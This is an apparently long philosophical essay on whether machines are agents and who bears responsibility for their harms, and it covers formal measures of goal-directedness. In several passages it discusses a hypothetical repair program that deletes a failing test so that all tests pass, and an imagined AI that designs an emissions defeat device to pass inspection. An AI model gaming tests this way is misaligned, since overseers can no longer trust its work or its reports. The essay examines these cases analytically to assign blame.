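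Véliz does not claim that the capacity to feel is enough for full moral agency. Psychopaths can feel pain and may be highly intelligent, but she agrees with philosophers who deny that they are full moral agents, because they lack guilt and compassion. She also thinks we can understand a particular pain without having felt it. For example, a man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he has been in pain in other ways.

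A functionalist about morality would reject the third step and count a system as a moral agent if it responds appropriately to moral considerations and changes its behaviour when people criticise it. Véliz replies that programmed rules can only be stand-ins for moral reasons. An engineer might tell a robot never to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer, but vaccinating a child is right even though it makes the child cry. The engineer can add an exception for vaccinations, but there will always be another case nobody thought of. This is a good objection to a robot with a list of rules, but it applies less clearly to systems that learn from a very large number of cases. It also concerns how well a machine would judge rather than whether it feels.

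Véliz says her more important worry is that treating algorithms as moral agents will lead people to excuse those who design and use the algorithms. Even if she is right, this effect is not evidence that algorithms lack moral agency, because it would be just as good a reason to avoid the label if they had it.

Most of Véliz's argument does not affect the moderate definition, because that definition does not involve moral reasons. The exception is her remark that robots have no desires. If a desire has to be felt, she is probably right about current robots, but the moderate definition requires only a goal that guides behaviour. Véliz accepts that algorithms have goals in some sense. In reply to people who speak of AI systems as having "drives", she says that goal-driven behaviour can be evidence of how dangerous a system might become, but not of moral agency.

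### Whether the word "agent" misleads

Fritz and colleagues object to Floridi and Sanders's use of "moral agents" and, more generally, to the use of "agency" for machines. They first argue that people look for moral agents to find out who is responsible. Floridi and Sanders's artificial moral agents are never responsible, so calling them moral agents does not help. We would not call an avalanche, a chainsaw or a rabid dog moral, though each can cause suffering.

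The comparison with an avalanche is a little unfair, since an avalanche can't change the rules by which it behaves and so is not an agent by Floridi and Sanders's criteria. The dog is a better example, but Floridi and Sanders would accept it, because they say animals can be moral agents. Fritz and colleagues are still right that the label "moral agent" adds very little. If a program discriminates, its owners can repair it or switch it off without first deciding whether it is a moral agent.

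Amazon developed a system to rate job applicants' technical skills. The system penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon shut it down after failing to fully prevent the discrimination. This settled whether to correct or remove the system, but not who was to blame.

Fritz and colleagues show how hard it can be to settle who is responsible when a machine-learning system harms someone. They list eight candidates: the system itself, the users who must work with a system they don't understand, the managers who chose it, the organisation as a whole, the data scientists, the people whose past decisions became training data, the software engineers, and the developers of the general-purpose algorithm. Most can offer some excuse. For instance, the engineers could not foresee what the system would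 learn, and the people who supplied the data often did not know they were doing so.

This leads to their second argument, which also applies to the moderate definition. If people say that a machine acted, they may stop looking for the humans behind it. Fritz and colleagues therefore think it is misleading to use one word for people, computer systems and the interaction between them, even if the speaker insists that only people are responsible. They suggest "factor", "cause" or "actor" for the machine's part.

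The danger is real, since a manager who wants to avoid blame can say that "the AI decided". But of the suggested words, "actor" implies responsibility almost as strongly as "agent", and "factor" applies equally to the program and to the electricity that powers it. Describing a machine as an agent can also help us find the responsible people. The repair program deletes a failing test because its target is "all tests pass". Once we know this, we can ask who chose the target, whether they should have foreseen the shortcut, and who gave the program permission to delete files, none of which we would be prompted to ask by calling the program a factor in the deletion.

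### Whether agents are responsible by definition

A more direct challenge, in Tollon's *Artificial Systems*, holds that agency is "ascriptive", meaning that we attribute it to a machine rather than discover it by examining the machine. On this view, when we attribute agency, we are interested in whether the agent is responsible for its actions. We should therefore stop looking for metaphysical criteria and ask what reasons we have for wanting to treat artificial systems as agents, given the human institutions in which they operate.

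If this view is correct, there can be no agency without responsibility, and the moderate definition tests for the wrong sort of thing. The view has some appeal, because people often ask "Who did this?" to decide whom to blame. A customer who asks who booked the wrong flight, for example, probably wants to know who is at fault.

We ask what someone did, and why, even when blame is not at issue. A parent who sees a baby stretching towards a hot pan needs to know whether the baby is trying to reach it, because if so, moving the pan will change where the baby reaches. An engineer needs to know whether a program is pursuing a target or stuck in a loop, because if it is pursuing a target, blocking one route may make it look for another. These questions have correct answers, which don't depend on whether anyone wants to hold the baby or the program responsible.

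In an older debate about human action, H. L. A. Hart suggested that the main function of a sentence such as "He did it" is to ascribe responsibility. Peter Geach objected that people also use such sentences without ascribing anything, for instance after "if". Someone who says "If the program deleted the test, the log will show it" has not attributed anything to the program, but "the program deleted the test" means the same there as it does in a flat assertion. This objection applies to Tollon only if the ascriptive view is about what these sentences mean. If the view is only about why we care about them, it is compatible with the moderate definition.

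Tollon's earlier paper, *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, starts instead from the usual definition of an agent, which does not mention responsibility. The paper describes a military drone that flies to a target without further human control once someone has programmed the location. The location is wrong, and the drone kills civilians. The drone is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but the mistake was human and nobody would hold the drone morally responsible. Tollon concludes that we should keep autonomy and moral responsibility distinct. It seems reasonable to keep agency and moral responsibility distinct too.

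### The Volkswagen emissions software

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, allow that a machine can be part of the agency behind a wrong without bearing any responsibility for it. Their main example is the Volkswagen software that Longin also mentions. In 2015 the United States Environmental Protection Agency discovered that the company's diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that used the car's sensors to detect emissions tests. It turned on emission-reducing equipment during a test and turned it off in ordinary driving, possibly to save fuel or improve performance. Emissions on the road could then reach 40 times the legal limit.

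Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish three kinds of agency in this case. The software had causal agency, because it helped produce the result. The managers and engineers had intentional agency, because their intentions started the chain of causes. The managers, engineers and software together had triadic agency, which involves a user, a designer and an artefact. The user is whoever commissions the artefact, in this case the top managers, who wanted a car that met both a performance target and the emissions standard. They delegated this task to the engineers, who designed the software.

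This analysis separates the software's contribution from the question of blame. According to the managers, the engineers realised that the engines would never pass without expensive improvements, were afraid to say so, and acted on their own. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the managers had set both goals, and that creating a culture in which engineers feared the consequences of failure could count as setting off the fraud. To apportion blame, we therefore have to ask what the managers and engineers intended, but not what the software intended. Johnson and Verdicchio knew of nobody who had suggested that the software was responsible.

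The software is a poor candidate for agency even by the moderate definition. It detected whether a test was under way and could presumably get this wrong, but it applied a fixed instruction, and only people seem to have had the goal of passing the test.

Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that an advanced AI system has replaced the engineers. The managers tell it to make the car pass the test without making the car more expensive, and it invents a defeat device by itself. This scenario was more futuristic in 2018 than it is today, when programs routinely write code to meet a target. Under the moderate definition, the system would be an agent, because its goal and its representations of the engine and the test would cause it to write the software.

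Johnson and Verdicchio say instead that the system would have only causal agency, because it would be software running on a computer, and intentions are not computational. They admit that they have no decisive evidence against the theory that mental states are computational, so their argument is a weak reason to deny that the system acts intentionally.

Johnson and Verdicchio would trace responsibility back to human decisions even if an AI system turned out to have intentions. They regard responsibility as a way of motivating people to behave well, so it should fall on those who can make bad outcomes less likely. If an AI system designed a defeat device, they would examine the decisions of the managers who gave it the goal and the people who built it. The managers might have asked for a system that solved problems whether or not the solutions were legal. The builders might have ignored an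 instruction to keep it within the law, or negligently failed to ask whether it would operate where legal requirements applied.

This is a good argument for holding the people responsible, but it does not show that only people can be responsible. If responsibility is just a way of changing behaviour, a system that learns from penalties could also be a suitable target. Johnson and Verdicchio could reply that penalising such a system is correction and not blame, but they would then need to explain what blame involves besides its effects on behaviour. Holding the system responsible would not excuse the people either, just as a manager who orders a fraud is no less to blame because the employee who carries it out is also to blame.

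### Free will and the distance to responsibility

Johnson has also argued, in work that Tollon discusses, that machines, unlike people, are not responsible for what they do because they don't choose freely how to act. Tollon objects that this assumes a controversial theory of free will, on which free choices cannot be the inevitable results of earlier causes. If the theory is false, machines may have the kind of freedom that responsibility requires.

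List's account of free will, which is compatible with a deterministic physical world, has three conditions. A being with free will must be an intentional agent, have alternative possibilities to choose between, and have causal control over its actions. A system that meets the moderate definition of agency already meets the first condition. It also seems to meet the third, since List takes causal control to mean that intentional states make the difference to actions. His account therefore adds only the second condition to the moderate definition.

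An ordinary computer seems to fail the requirement that alternatives be open to it, because its next state follows from its present one. List replies that whether alternatives are open depends on the level at which we describe the system. The same beliefs and goals can go with many different physical states, which may lead to different actions. A complete physical description might therefore leave only one possible future while a description in terms of beliefs and goals leaves several. List thinks the second description is the relevant one for free will, because choosing is something agents do, and agency is not a concept in physics.

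The system with a model of the two levers is a difficult case for this reply. It always pulls the lever with the higher value, so a description of its representations and values is enough to determine what it will do, without mentioning its circuits. A defender of List could say that the right lever remains an option even when the left one is worth more, since the system compares the results of pulling each. Similarly, a woman who would never sell her house for a pound could still do so, and her good reasons for refusing don't remove the option. This seems a sensible way to think about options, but someone who believes that freedom requires an open future will find it too weak.

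If List is right, a machine that meets the moderate definition and chooses among options may already have free will. Many people think free will is the main thing that makes humans responsible and machines not, so such a machine would be fairly close to being responsible. But meeting the conditions would not be enough, since a cat choosing between two chairs might also meet all three, and people don't hold cats responsible for their choices.

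In their work on group agents, List and Pettit argue that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it also faces a choice between better and worse options, can make moral judgements about those options, and has enough control to choose between them. They think companies can meet these conditions, even though a company presumably has no feelings apart from those of its members. This is awkward for the view that moral agency requires consciousness, but Véliz could answer that a company, unlike a machine, has conscious members who supply its moral understanding.

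The repair program that deletes the failing test has better and worse options, and on List's account it may control which one it takes. We can suppose that it doesn't understand the difference between fixing the code and cheating the engineer, in which case it fails the condition about judgement. Engineers might be able to build a later program that does understand the difference. List and Pettit's conditions would then give us grounds to hold that program responsible, but Véliz would say that a program that feels nothing cannot understand what is wrong with cheating.

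## Whether the definition admits thermostats and other simple devices

The moderate definition requires neither feelings nor an understanding of right and wrong, so a system can meet it fairly cheaply. According to the permissiveness objection, a system can meet it far too cheaply. The objection usually takes the form of a reductio, an argument that refutes a claim by deriving something false from it:

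1. Suppose that anything that has representations and goals, and acts because of them, is an agent.
2. A thermostat registers the temperature of a room, has a set point, and switches the heating on or off to bring the room to that point.
3. Therefore, a thermostat is an agent.
4. But a thermostat is obviously not an agent, so the definition is wrong.

Defenders of the moderate definition can deny that a thermostat really has representations and goals, accept that it is an agent, or add a condition that it does not meet. An added condition may exclude thermostats but still admit machines that are even less plausible agents.

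### A thermostat, a calculator, a chess program and a stored table

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as the room warms. When the room cools, the strip straightens until it touches a contact and closes the heating circuit. Turning the dial moves the contact.

The bottle-lifting robot counted as an agent when "representation" was taken to mean a state that can be wrong and that guides behaviour even when it is wrong. The curve of the thermostat's strip seems to qualify. If sunlight falls on the thermostat, the strip bends and the heating stays off in a cold room, which is much the same mistake as when the robot closes its gripper on empty air. The set point also affects behaviour in the right way, since turning the dial changes the temperature at which the heating comes on.

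The thermostat still differs from the robot in two ways. The robot copes with many arrangements of objects, whereas the thermostat registers one quantity and has two responses to it, which puts it close to Pettit's sunflower. The thermostat also has no representation of what closing the circuit does. *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, notes that a thermostat does not predict consequences, search through possible actions or learn from results. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, below the set point, it will run the heater indefinitely, even though the reading never rises. So the thermostat meets the three conditions on a weak reading, but not if acting because of a goal requires representing how the act serves the goal.

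A pocket calculator does worse than the thermostat because it fails the condition about goals, even though people use it for a purpose. Its internal states stand for numbers, and a faulty circuit can make them wrong, but none of them sets a result for it to work towards. The thermostat goes on heating until the strip reaches a certain curve, whereas the calculator carries out its steps and stops, without correcting a wrong answer.

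A traditional chess program meets all three conditions. It stores the position of the pieces, assigns scores to positions, and searches through possible moves and replies for the line of play that leads to the best score. The lever system with a model uses the same kind of procedure. The program's surroundings are limited to a chessboard, but the definition doesn't require an agent's surroundings to be any wider.

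The philosopher Ned Block imagined a very different machine in 1981. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a person types something, the machine looks up a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Nobody could build it, because even if a person had only 1,000 things to say at each turn, twenty turns would allow $1000^{20} = 10^{60}$ sequences. But if it existed, it would talk as well as its programmers. It might ask for directions to the station and complain when it got bad ones. Yet it would keep track only of its place in the stored conversations, and no state inside it would represent the station or set getting there as a goal.

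Block's machine has rich behaviour but the wrong internal arrangement. The thermostat has the opposite problem, since its internal arrangement is roughly right but it has hardly any behaviour. A condition based only on how impressive the behaviour is will therefore exclude the thermostat and admit Block's machine. Realists about representations can easily exclude Block's machine but have more trouble excluding the thermostat.

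### Accepting thermostats as agents

Some authors accept the conclusion of the reductio. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, note that people have long disagreed about whether thermostats and guided torpedoes are agents. They set this question aside and study "as-if" agency, the ways a system behaves as though it were an agent. They think a theory should explain in what sense a thermostat resembles an agent, even if the sceptics are right that it isn't one.

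Counting thermostats as agents has few practical consequences, since the moderate definition does not imply that agents are responsible for anything or have rights. But it makes the conclusion that some machines are agents much less interesting. Someone who wonders whether a code-repairing program really acts would learn little from hearing that it acts in the sense that a thermostat does. One could add that agency comes in degrees and that a thermostat has very little.

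It is also hard to admit thermostats without admitting other systems. McGregor and colleagues imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs. The theorist tries to attribute to the system a goal and a belief about its environment that together make its behaviour optimal, meaning that it has the best possible chance of reaching the goal at least once. They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For instance, if the goal is something that will happen whatever the system does, any behaviour is optimal.

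The theorist could make the test stricter by requiring a goal and a set of beliefs for which the system's actual behaviour is the *only* optimal behaviour. But McGregor and colleagues show that a system has such an interpretation if and only if it is deterministic. A stone that stays where it is whatever happens is deterministic, so it qualifies along with the thermostat. Anyone who accepts the thermostat because it can be interpreted as having goals must also accept the stone, unless some further condition excludes it.

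### Dretske's learning requirement

Fred Dretske thought that what a state indicates can explain a system's own behaviour only if the state came to control that behaviour because of what it indicates, and that this happens through learning. The bending of a thermostat's strip indicates the temperature and closes the circuit, but the thermostat did not learn to connect the two. An engineer who knew what the bending indicates wired the strip to control the circuit.

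Suppose a rat gets food by pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. After some trials, it presses when it sees the light. A brain state that indicates the light now controls the pressing, and it gained that control through learning because it indicates the light. A thermostat's temperature sensor controls the heating because an engineer knew what the sensor indicates and connected it to the heating, not because the thermostat learned to use it.

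This explains well why people feel that a thermostat's purpose belongs to somebody else, but as a condition on agency it excludes too much. Suppose a robot spends six months learning to stack shelves, and the company then copies its software into a thousand new robots. The copies have the same internal states as the original and move in the same way, but none of them has learned anything. It would be odd to count only the original as an agent. Dretske's defenders could say that the copies inherit the original's history. But the thermostat also has a history, in which engineers tried out different strips and kept the ones that worked, and it is not obvious why the robot's learning passes to its copies while the engineers' testing does not pass to the thermostat.

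The condition also admits too much. Butlin accepted that systems trained by supervised learning meet Dretske's criteria, so a program that has learned to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs would qualify, though it isn't trying to bring anything about. Some thermostats now learn what time a household gets up, but that hardly settles whether they act.

Flexibility is a more promising condition than learning because it concerns what a system can do now. The hard-wired bottle robot has it, while the thermostat has very little. But nobody has said how much flexibility is enough, the same problem that arose with Pettit's sunflower.

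### Whether goals explain more than the mechanism does

The remaining reply is that we should ascribe goals to a system only if doing so explains more than a description of its mechanism. Dung excluded the pocket calculator on this ground. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, apply the same idea to three of Dennett's examples. If we said that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict its path more easily. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is at the other extreme. Its policy network can choose strong moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a good deal.

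Thermostats are a borderline case. Dennett called them the simplest artefacts that can sustain the intentional stance. A thermostat's behaviour can be described as a reaction ("if the temperature is below the set point, start heating") or as a goal ("keep the temperature close to the set point"). The two descriptions are about equally simple, so neither has a clear advantage.

This reply therefore makes the thermostat a borderline case, which seems about right. It is less satisfactory for the policy network, which resembles the habitual lever system because it chooses good moves without searching through their results. The simplicity of the phrase "wants to win" may reflect the training that produced the network rather than anything the network represents. The reply is even less satisfactory for Block's machine. A description of its table would be astronomically long, so the goal description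 would be far simpler, even though the machine consists only of the table.

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) check whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its holding beliefs about a hidden state and acting optimally on them, rather than comparing predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which a decision-maker must choose actions without seeing the full state of the world. Their test should suit realists better, because it concerns what happens inside the system. But consistency may be easy to achieve. McGregor and colleagues report that the conditions for a closely related kind of interpretation are relatively weak, and that such interpretations are not unique.

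### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison between goals and mechanisms into a calculation. They consider two sets of hypotheses about a system that receives inputs $x$ and produces outputs $y$. A "device" hypothesis is a rule $d$ that says directly how likely each output is after each history of inputs and outputs. An "agent" hypothesis specifies a goal $u$, and its predictions $\pi_u$ come from working out which outputs would best achieve that goal, with some allowance for mistakes. Each set gives the observed behaviour an average probability:

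$$M_d = \sum_d w_d \, d(y \mid x) \qquad M_g = \sum_u w_u \, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

The weights $w$ are prior probabilities, and within each set they add up to 1. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move, which still allowed more than $10^{14}$ deterministic devices. An agent could have one of four goals, one for each balloon. The numbers below are negative logarithms of the probability that each set assigned to the triangle's path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

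| Path of the triangle | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path to the magenta balloon favours the agent hypothesis by about 940 to 1. Even the clumsy path to the blue balloon favours it, because a simple reactive device would have been unlikely to reach that balloon by any path.

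The results depend on which hypotheses are available. The triangle that headed for one balloon and then another looks like an agent only if agents may change their goals. If their goals must stay fixed, the figure for the agent hypothesis rises from 30.3 to 92.1, and the device hypothesis fits better. Orseau and colleagues also remark that one might be tempted to say the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls. The experiment did not test this because avoiding walls was not among the four goals.

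A simpler example shows how much the choice of devices matters. Suppose a triangle makes ten moves, each in one of four directions, and every move takes it closer to a balloon. The agent hypothesis gives each of these moves a probability of 0.9. The only device under consideration is a directionless one that gives every move a probability of 0.25. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.9^{10}}{0.25^{10}} = 3.6^{10} \approx 366{,}000$$

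With equal priors, the probability that the triangle is an agent is then about 0.999997, but this shows only that the triangle isn't wandering at random.

Now add a device that contains a list of all the squares on the grid with an arrow on each, and that follows the arrow nine times out of ten. The arrows happen to point towards the balloon. This device also gives each observed move a probability of 0.9. Suppose we think it rather contrived and give it only a thousandth of the total weight for devices, leaving the rest to the directionless device. Then

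$$M_d = 0.999 \times 0.25^{10} + 0.001 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.00035$$

and the ratio falls from 366,000 to about 997. If we give the list a tenth of the weight, the ratio is about 10.

More observations of the same kind do not help. If a device $d^*$ with weight $w$ predicts the behaviour as well as the agent hypothesis does, so that $d^* = M_g$, then

$$M_d \geq w \, d^* \quad \text{and therefore} \quad \frac{M_g}{M_d} \leq \frac{1}{w}$$

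After a hundred moves, the evidence would favor the agent hypothesis over the directionless device by more than $10^{55}$ to 1, but it could never favor it over the larger set of devices by more than 1,000 to 1. Someone who initially thought devices were 1,000 times as common as agents would still be undecided, because once both hypotheses predict equally well, the conclusion depends on the prior.

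The prior need not be arbitrary. If the balloon can move, the list needs a separate set of arrows for each place the balloon might be. On a grid of 100 squares that makes about 10,000 arrows, while "go to the balloon" stays the same length. A prior that favours short descriptions would favour the agent hypothesis in a varied environment. Orseau and colleagues consider such a prior, which gives a description of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. But they point out that a device can also be a program, and one short program can compute and make the best moves for any goal. The penalty for describing an agent as a device is then at most the length of that program, however varied the environment.

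One proposal is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones. This introduces the opposite problem, because agent hypotheses are not penalised for time spent planning, so almost everything may look like an agent. The proposal compensates by penalising descriptions of goals twice as heavily. These adjustments make the test more sensible, but they also show that expectations about the right answer are guiding the choice of prior.

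Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective and say that it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge. Followers of Dennett may accept that. Realists object more fundamentally that the test treats "agent" and "device" as competing hypotheses, when the moderate definition counts a device as an agent if it works out the best route to a goal and then takes it. Both hypotheses predict exactly the same switching for the thermostat, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 and observing the thermostat doesn't change the probability.

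### Measuring goal-directedness against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they compare the hypothesis that a system has a goal only with pure chance. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, takes a policy $\pi$ (a system's way of choosing) and a utility function $U$ that says how good each outcome is:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_D \left( \log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|} \right) \right]$$

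$D$ is a decision, $\text{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The policies $\pi'$ are models of how something pursuing $U$ would behave at different levels of competence. Each is as random as possible while achieving a given average utility. For a single decision, the probability of option $d$ in situation $s$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])$. If $\beta$ is 0, the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows, the best option becomes more likely.

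Their main example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

A coin toss would score $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

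A thermostat scores high on this measure. If exactly one of "on" and "off" is best on each occasion and the thermostat always picks it, it scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. Scores add up over decisions, so a thermostat that switches correctly 1,000 times would score 693, while a chess program that makes 40 moves with 30 options each can score at most $40 \ln 30 \approx 136$. A thermostat wired backwards, which heats a hot room and lets a cold one get colder, scores the same as one that works, because the measure counts consistently bad results as no more accidental than consistently good ones. MacDermott and colleagues note this and say a minus sign could correct it.

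These scores make sense if the measure is about evidence. It measures how unlikely it is that a system would do so well (or so badly) by accident, and nobody thinks a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by accident. One experiment took the best policies for crossing a small grid to a goal region, then enlarged the region from one square to four. The score for reaching the region fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would succeed with a larger region. But we can't tell from a high score whether the system itself has the goal or only its designer does.

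They also warn that a system's goal-directedness depends on which outcomes one measures. Any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs, since we can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. A stone, for example, would be perfectly directed towards staying put if "move" were one of its options.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the more fundamental objection that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their counterexamples are not convincing. For example, they say that if there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score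 available in that maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but only in the sense that none of them provides any evidence of a goal.

They apply the same argument to a stone that craves cheese and to a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes. They think the proof may not cover the black hole case, depending on what it means to affect a utility. The formula gives a score of 0 either way, because when every policy achieves the same utility, the only model available is the most random one, which is to choose at random.

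Their objection about granularity is much better. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, a thermostat's goal might be a room at 20 degrees or a strip with a certain curve. Both goals predict the same switching on an ordinary day. They predict different switching when the sun shines on the strip in a cold room, and the thermostat then behaves as the strip goal predicts. Unusual conditions can therefore narrow down what a system's goal is, though perhaps never to a single candidate. Uncertainty about which goal a system has is also different from uncertainty about whether it has one.

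Looking inside a system does not obviously solve the problem. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness from a neural network's internal activity, but Rajcic and Søgaard object that such classifiers also have to tell one goal from a slightly more specific one. They are more hopeful about a proposal by Everitt and colleagues to measure a system's capabilities and then how far it uses them for a given task. A thermostat would presumably do well on that test too, since it uses all its capabilities for one task.

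### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object to tests that consider only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe behaves optimally for stopping the water, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider. They also point out that comparing description lengths, as they interpret the approach of Orseau and colleagues, cannot work well when a system has only two possible outputs, because any rule for producing them is already about as short as it can be. Their own test is whether a system would change its way of choosing if its actions had different effects. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* later based its notion of "functional agency" on this test.

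Their example is a mouse on a row of three squares, starting in the middle. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1 - p)(1 - q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose an experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1 and the mouse has time to learn this. The chances are reversed, so a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. It would also switch if $q$ stayed the same but the ice became so slippery that $p$ fell to 0.25.

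In the formal version, $D$ is the system's choice and $U$ is the outcome it may care about. $\tilde{D}$ is the rule by which it chooses, and $\tilde{U}$ is the way the outcome depends on the rest of the world. $D$ is a decision aimed at $U$ if, with everything else fixed, there are two settings of $\tilde{U}$ for which

$$P(\tilde{D} \mid do(\tilde{U} = u_1)) \neq P(\tilde{D} \mid do(\tilde{U} = u_2))$$

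and if this difference disappears once $D$ no longer affects anything. The notation $do(\cdot)$ means that an experimenter sets the value instead of merely observing it. The second requirement ensures that the system changes its rule because of what its choices lead to. A mouse whose movements made no difference to where it ended up would have no reason to respond to a change in the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply this to the thermostat. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still close the circuit in a cold room and make the room colder, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to changes in the environment,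 but the policy it produces generally does not adapt after training stops.

This explains well what the thermostat lacks. The claim that the agent is the thermostat together with its engineers is less plausible, since engineers who may have died decades ago can hardly be part of what switched the heating on last night. Kenton and colleagues make the more modest claim that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

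MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this test, have since criticised it. The test depends on first deciding which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them, and the same mouse counts as an agent under one way of drawing the model but not under the other. It also gives only a yes or no answer, and they consider it theoretical and hard to apply in practice. But they concede that their own measure may fail when conditions change, and that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones.

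The test also classifies systems slightly differently from the moderate definition, because it observes them after they have had time to learn. The habitual lever system, which needed five unrewarded pulls to change its behavior, would pass as long as it was still learning, and so would the system with a model. To tell them apart, we have to look at what they do *before* they have tried the lever again. The test is hard to apply to a chess program for a different reason, which is that whether the program adapts depends on what we count as informing it. If we changed how knights move, it would keep following the old rules, but if we also updated its stored rules, it would immediately search for different moves.

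A critic could also build a thermostat that meets the definition by adding one rule to an ordinary one. The thermostat would store a single bit recording whether closing the circuit warms or cools the room, and the rule would flip that bit if ten minutes with the circuit closed had moved the temperature away from the set point. It would choose between "on" and "off" by combining the bit with the temperature and the set point, which is a minimal form of goal-directed control. If somebody swapped the heater for a cooler, the thermostat would get the first ten minutes wrong and then correct itself.

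The critic can repeat the reductio with the self-correcting thermostat, and the defender can no longer reply that the device has no representation of what its acts lead to. But it is also less obvious that this device is not an agent, since it has a goal, a representation of its surroundings and a connection between the two. The critic might object that it lacks feelings or a stake in the outcome, but that is a reason to adopt a different definition and doesn't show that this one contradicts itself. It seems better to accept the self-correcting thermostat as a very simple agent and to exclude the ordinary one.

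Excluding the ordinary thermostat in this way might also exclude Pettit's robot, which might follow fixed rules too. If its gripper began to knock bottles over instead of lifting them, the robot might go on knocking them over all day. The robot can handle a much wider range of situations than the thermostat, and we would have to rely on that difference to count only the robot as an agent. But there is no exact point at which a range becomes wide enough.

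## Whether language models act or only resemble things that act

A single language model can translate a contract, explain a joke and repair a program, so it does not share the thermostat's problem of responding to too little to be a convincing agent. The doubt about language models is closer to the one about Block's machine, which is that rich behaviour can come from the wrong internal arrangement.

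A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of human writing. They then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers and partly by reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding. Because the people who produced the original writing had beliefs and goals, a system that continues it well will seem to have them too, whether or not it does.

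### Hattiangadi's argument

At the Montreal symposium in May 2026, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that current language models are not agents in any meaningful sense. Facal reports that she described them as statistical systems that reproduce patterns in linguistic data and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. She accepted that people naturally interpret behaviour in intentional terms, but thought it a mistake to treat similar behaviour as evidence of agency. She worried less about machines becoming agents than about people already treating them as agents and trusting them for bad reasons.

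People readily see agency. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers of an animation of moving geometric shapes described pursuit, conflict and escape. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind that fluent text produces, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. A fluent conversation with a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that the chatbot is an agent. But people also see faces where there are faces, so this tendency doesn't show that the impression is wrong.

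An earlier paper, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025), gives a positive reason to think that the relevant states are missing. It starts from ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. She believes it is the animal, though everyone else can see that it is sports equipment. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her beliefs and intentions help to determine what her words mean. If a language model has no such states, nothing determines what its words mean.

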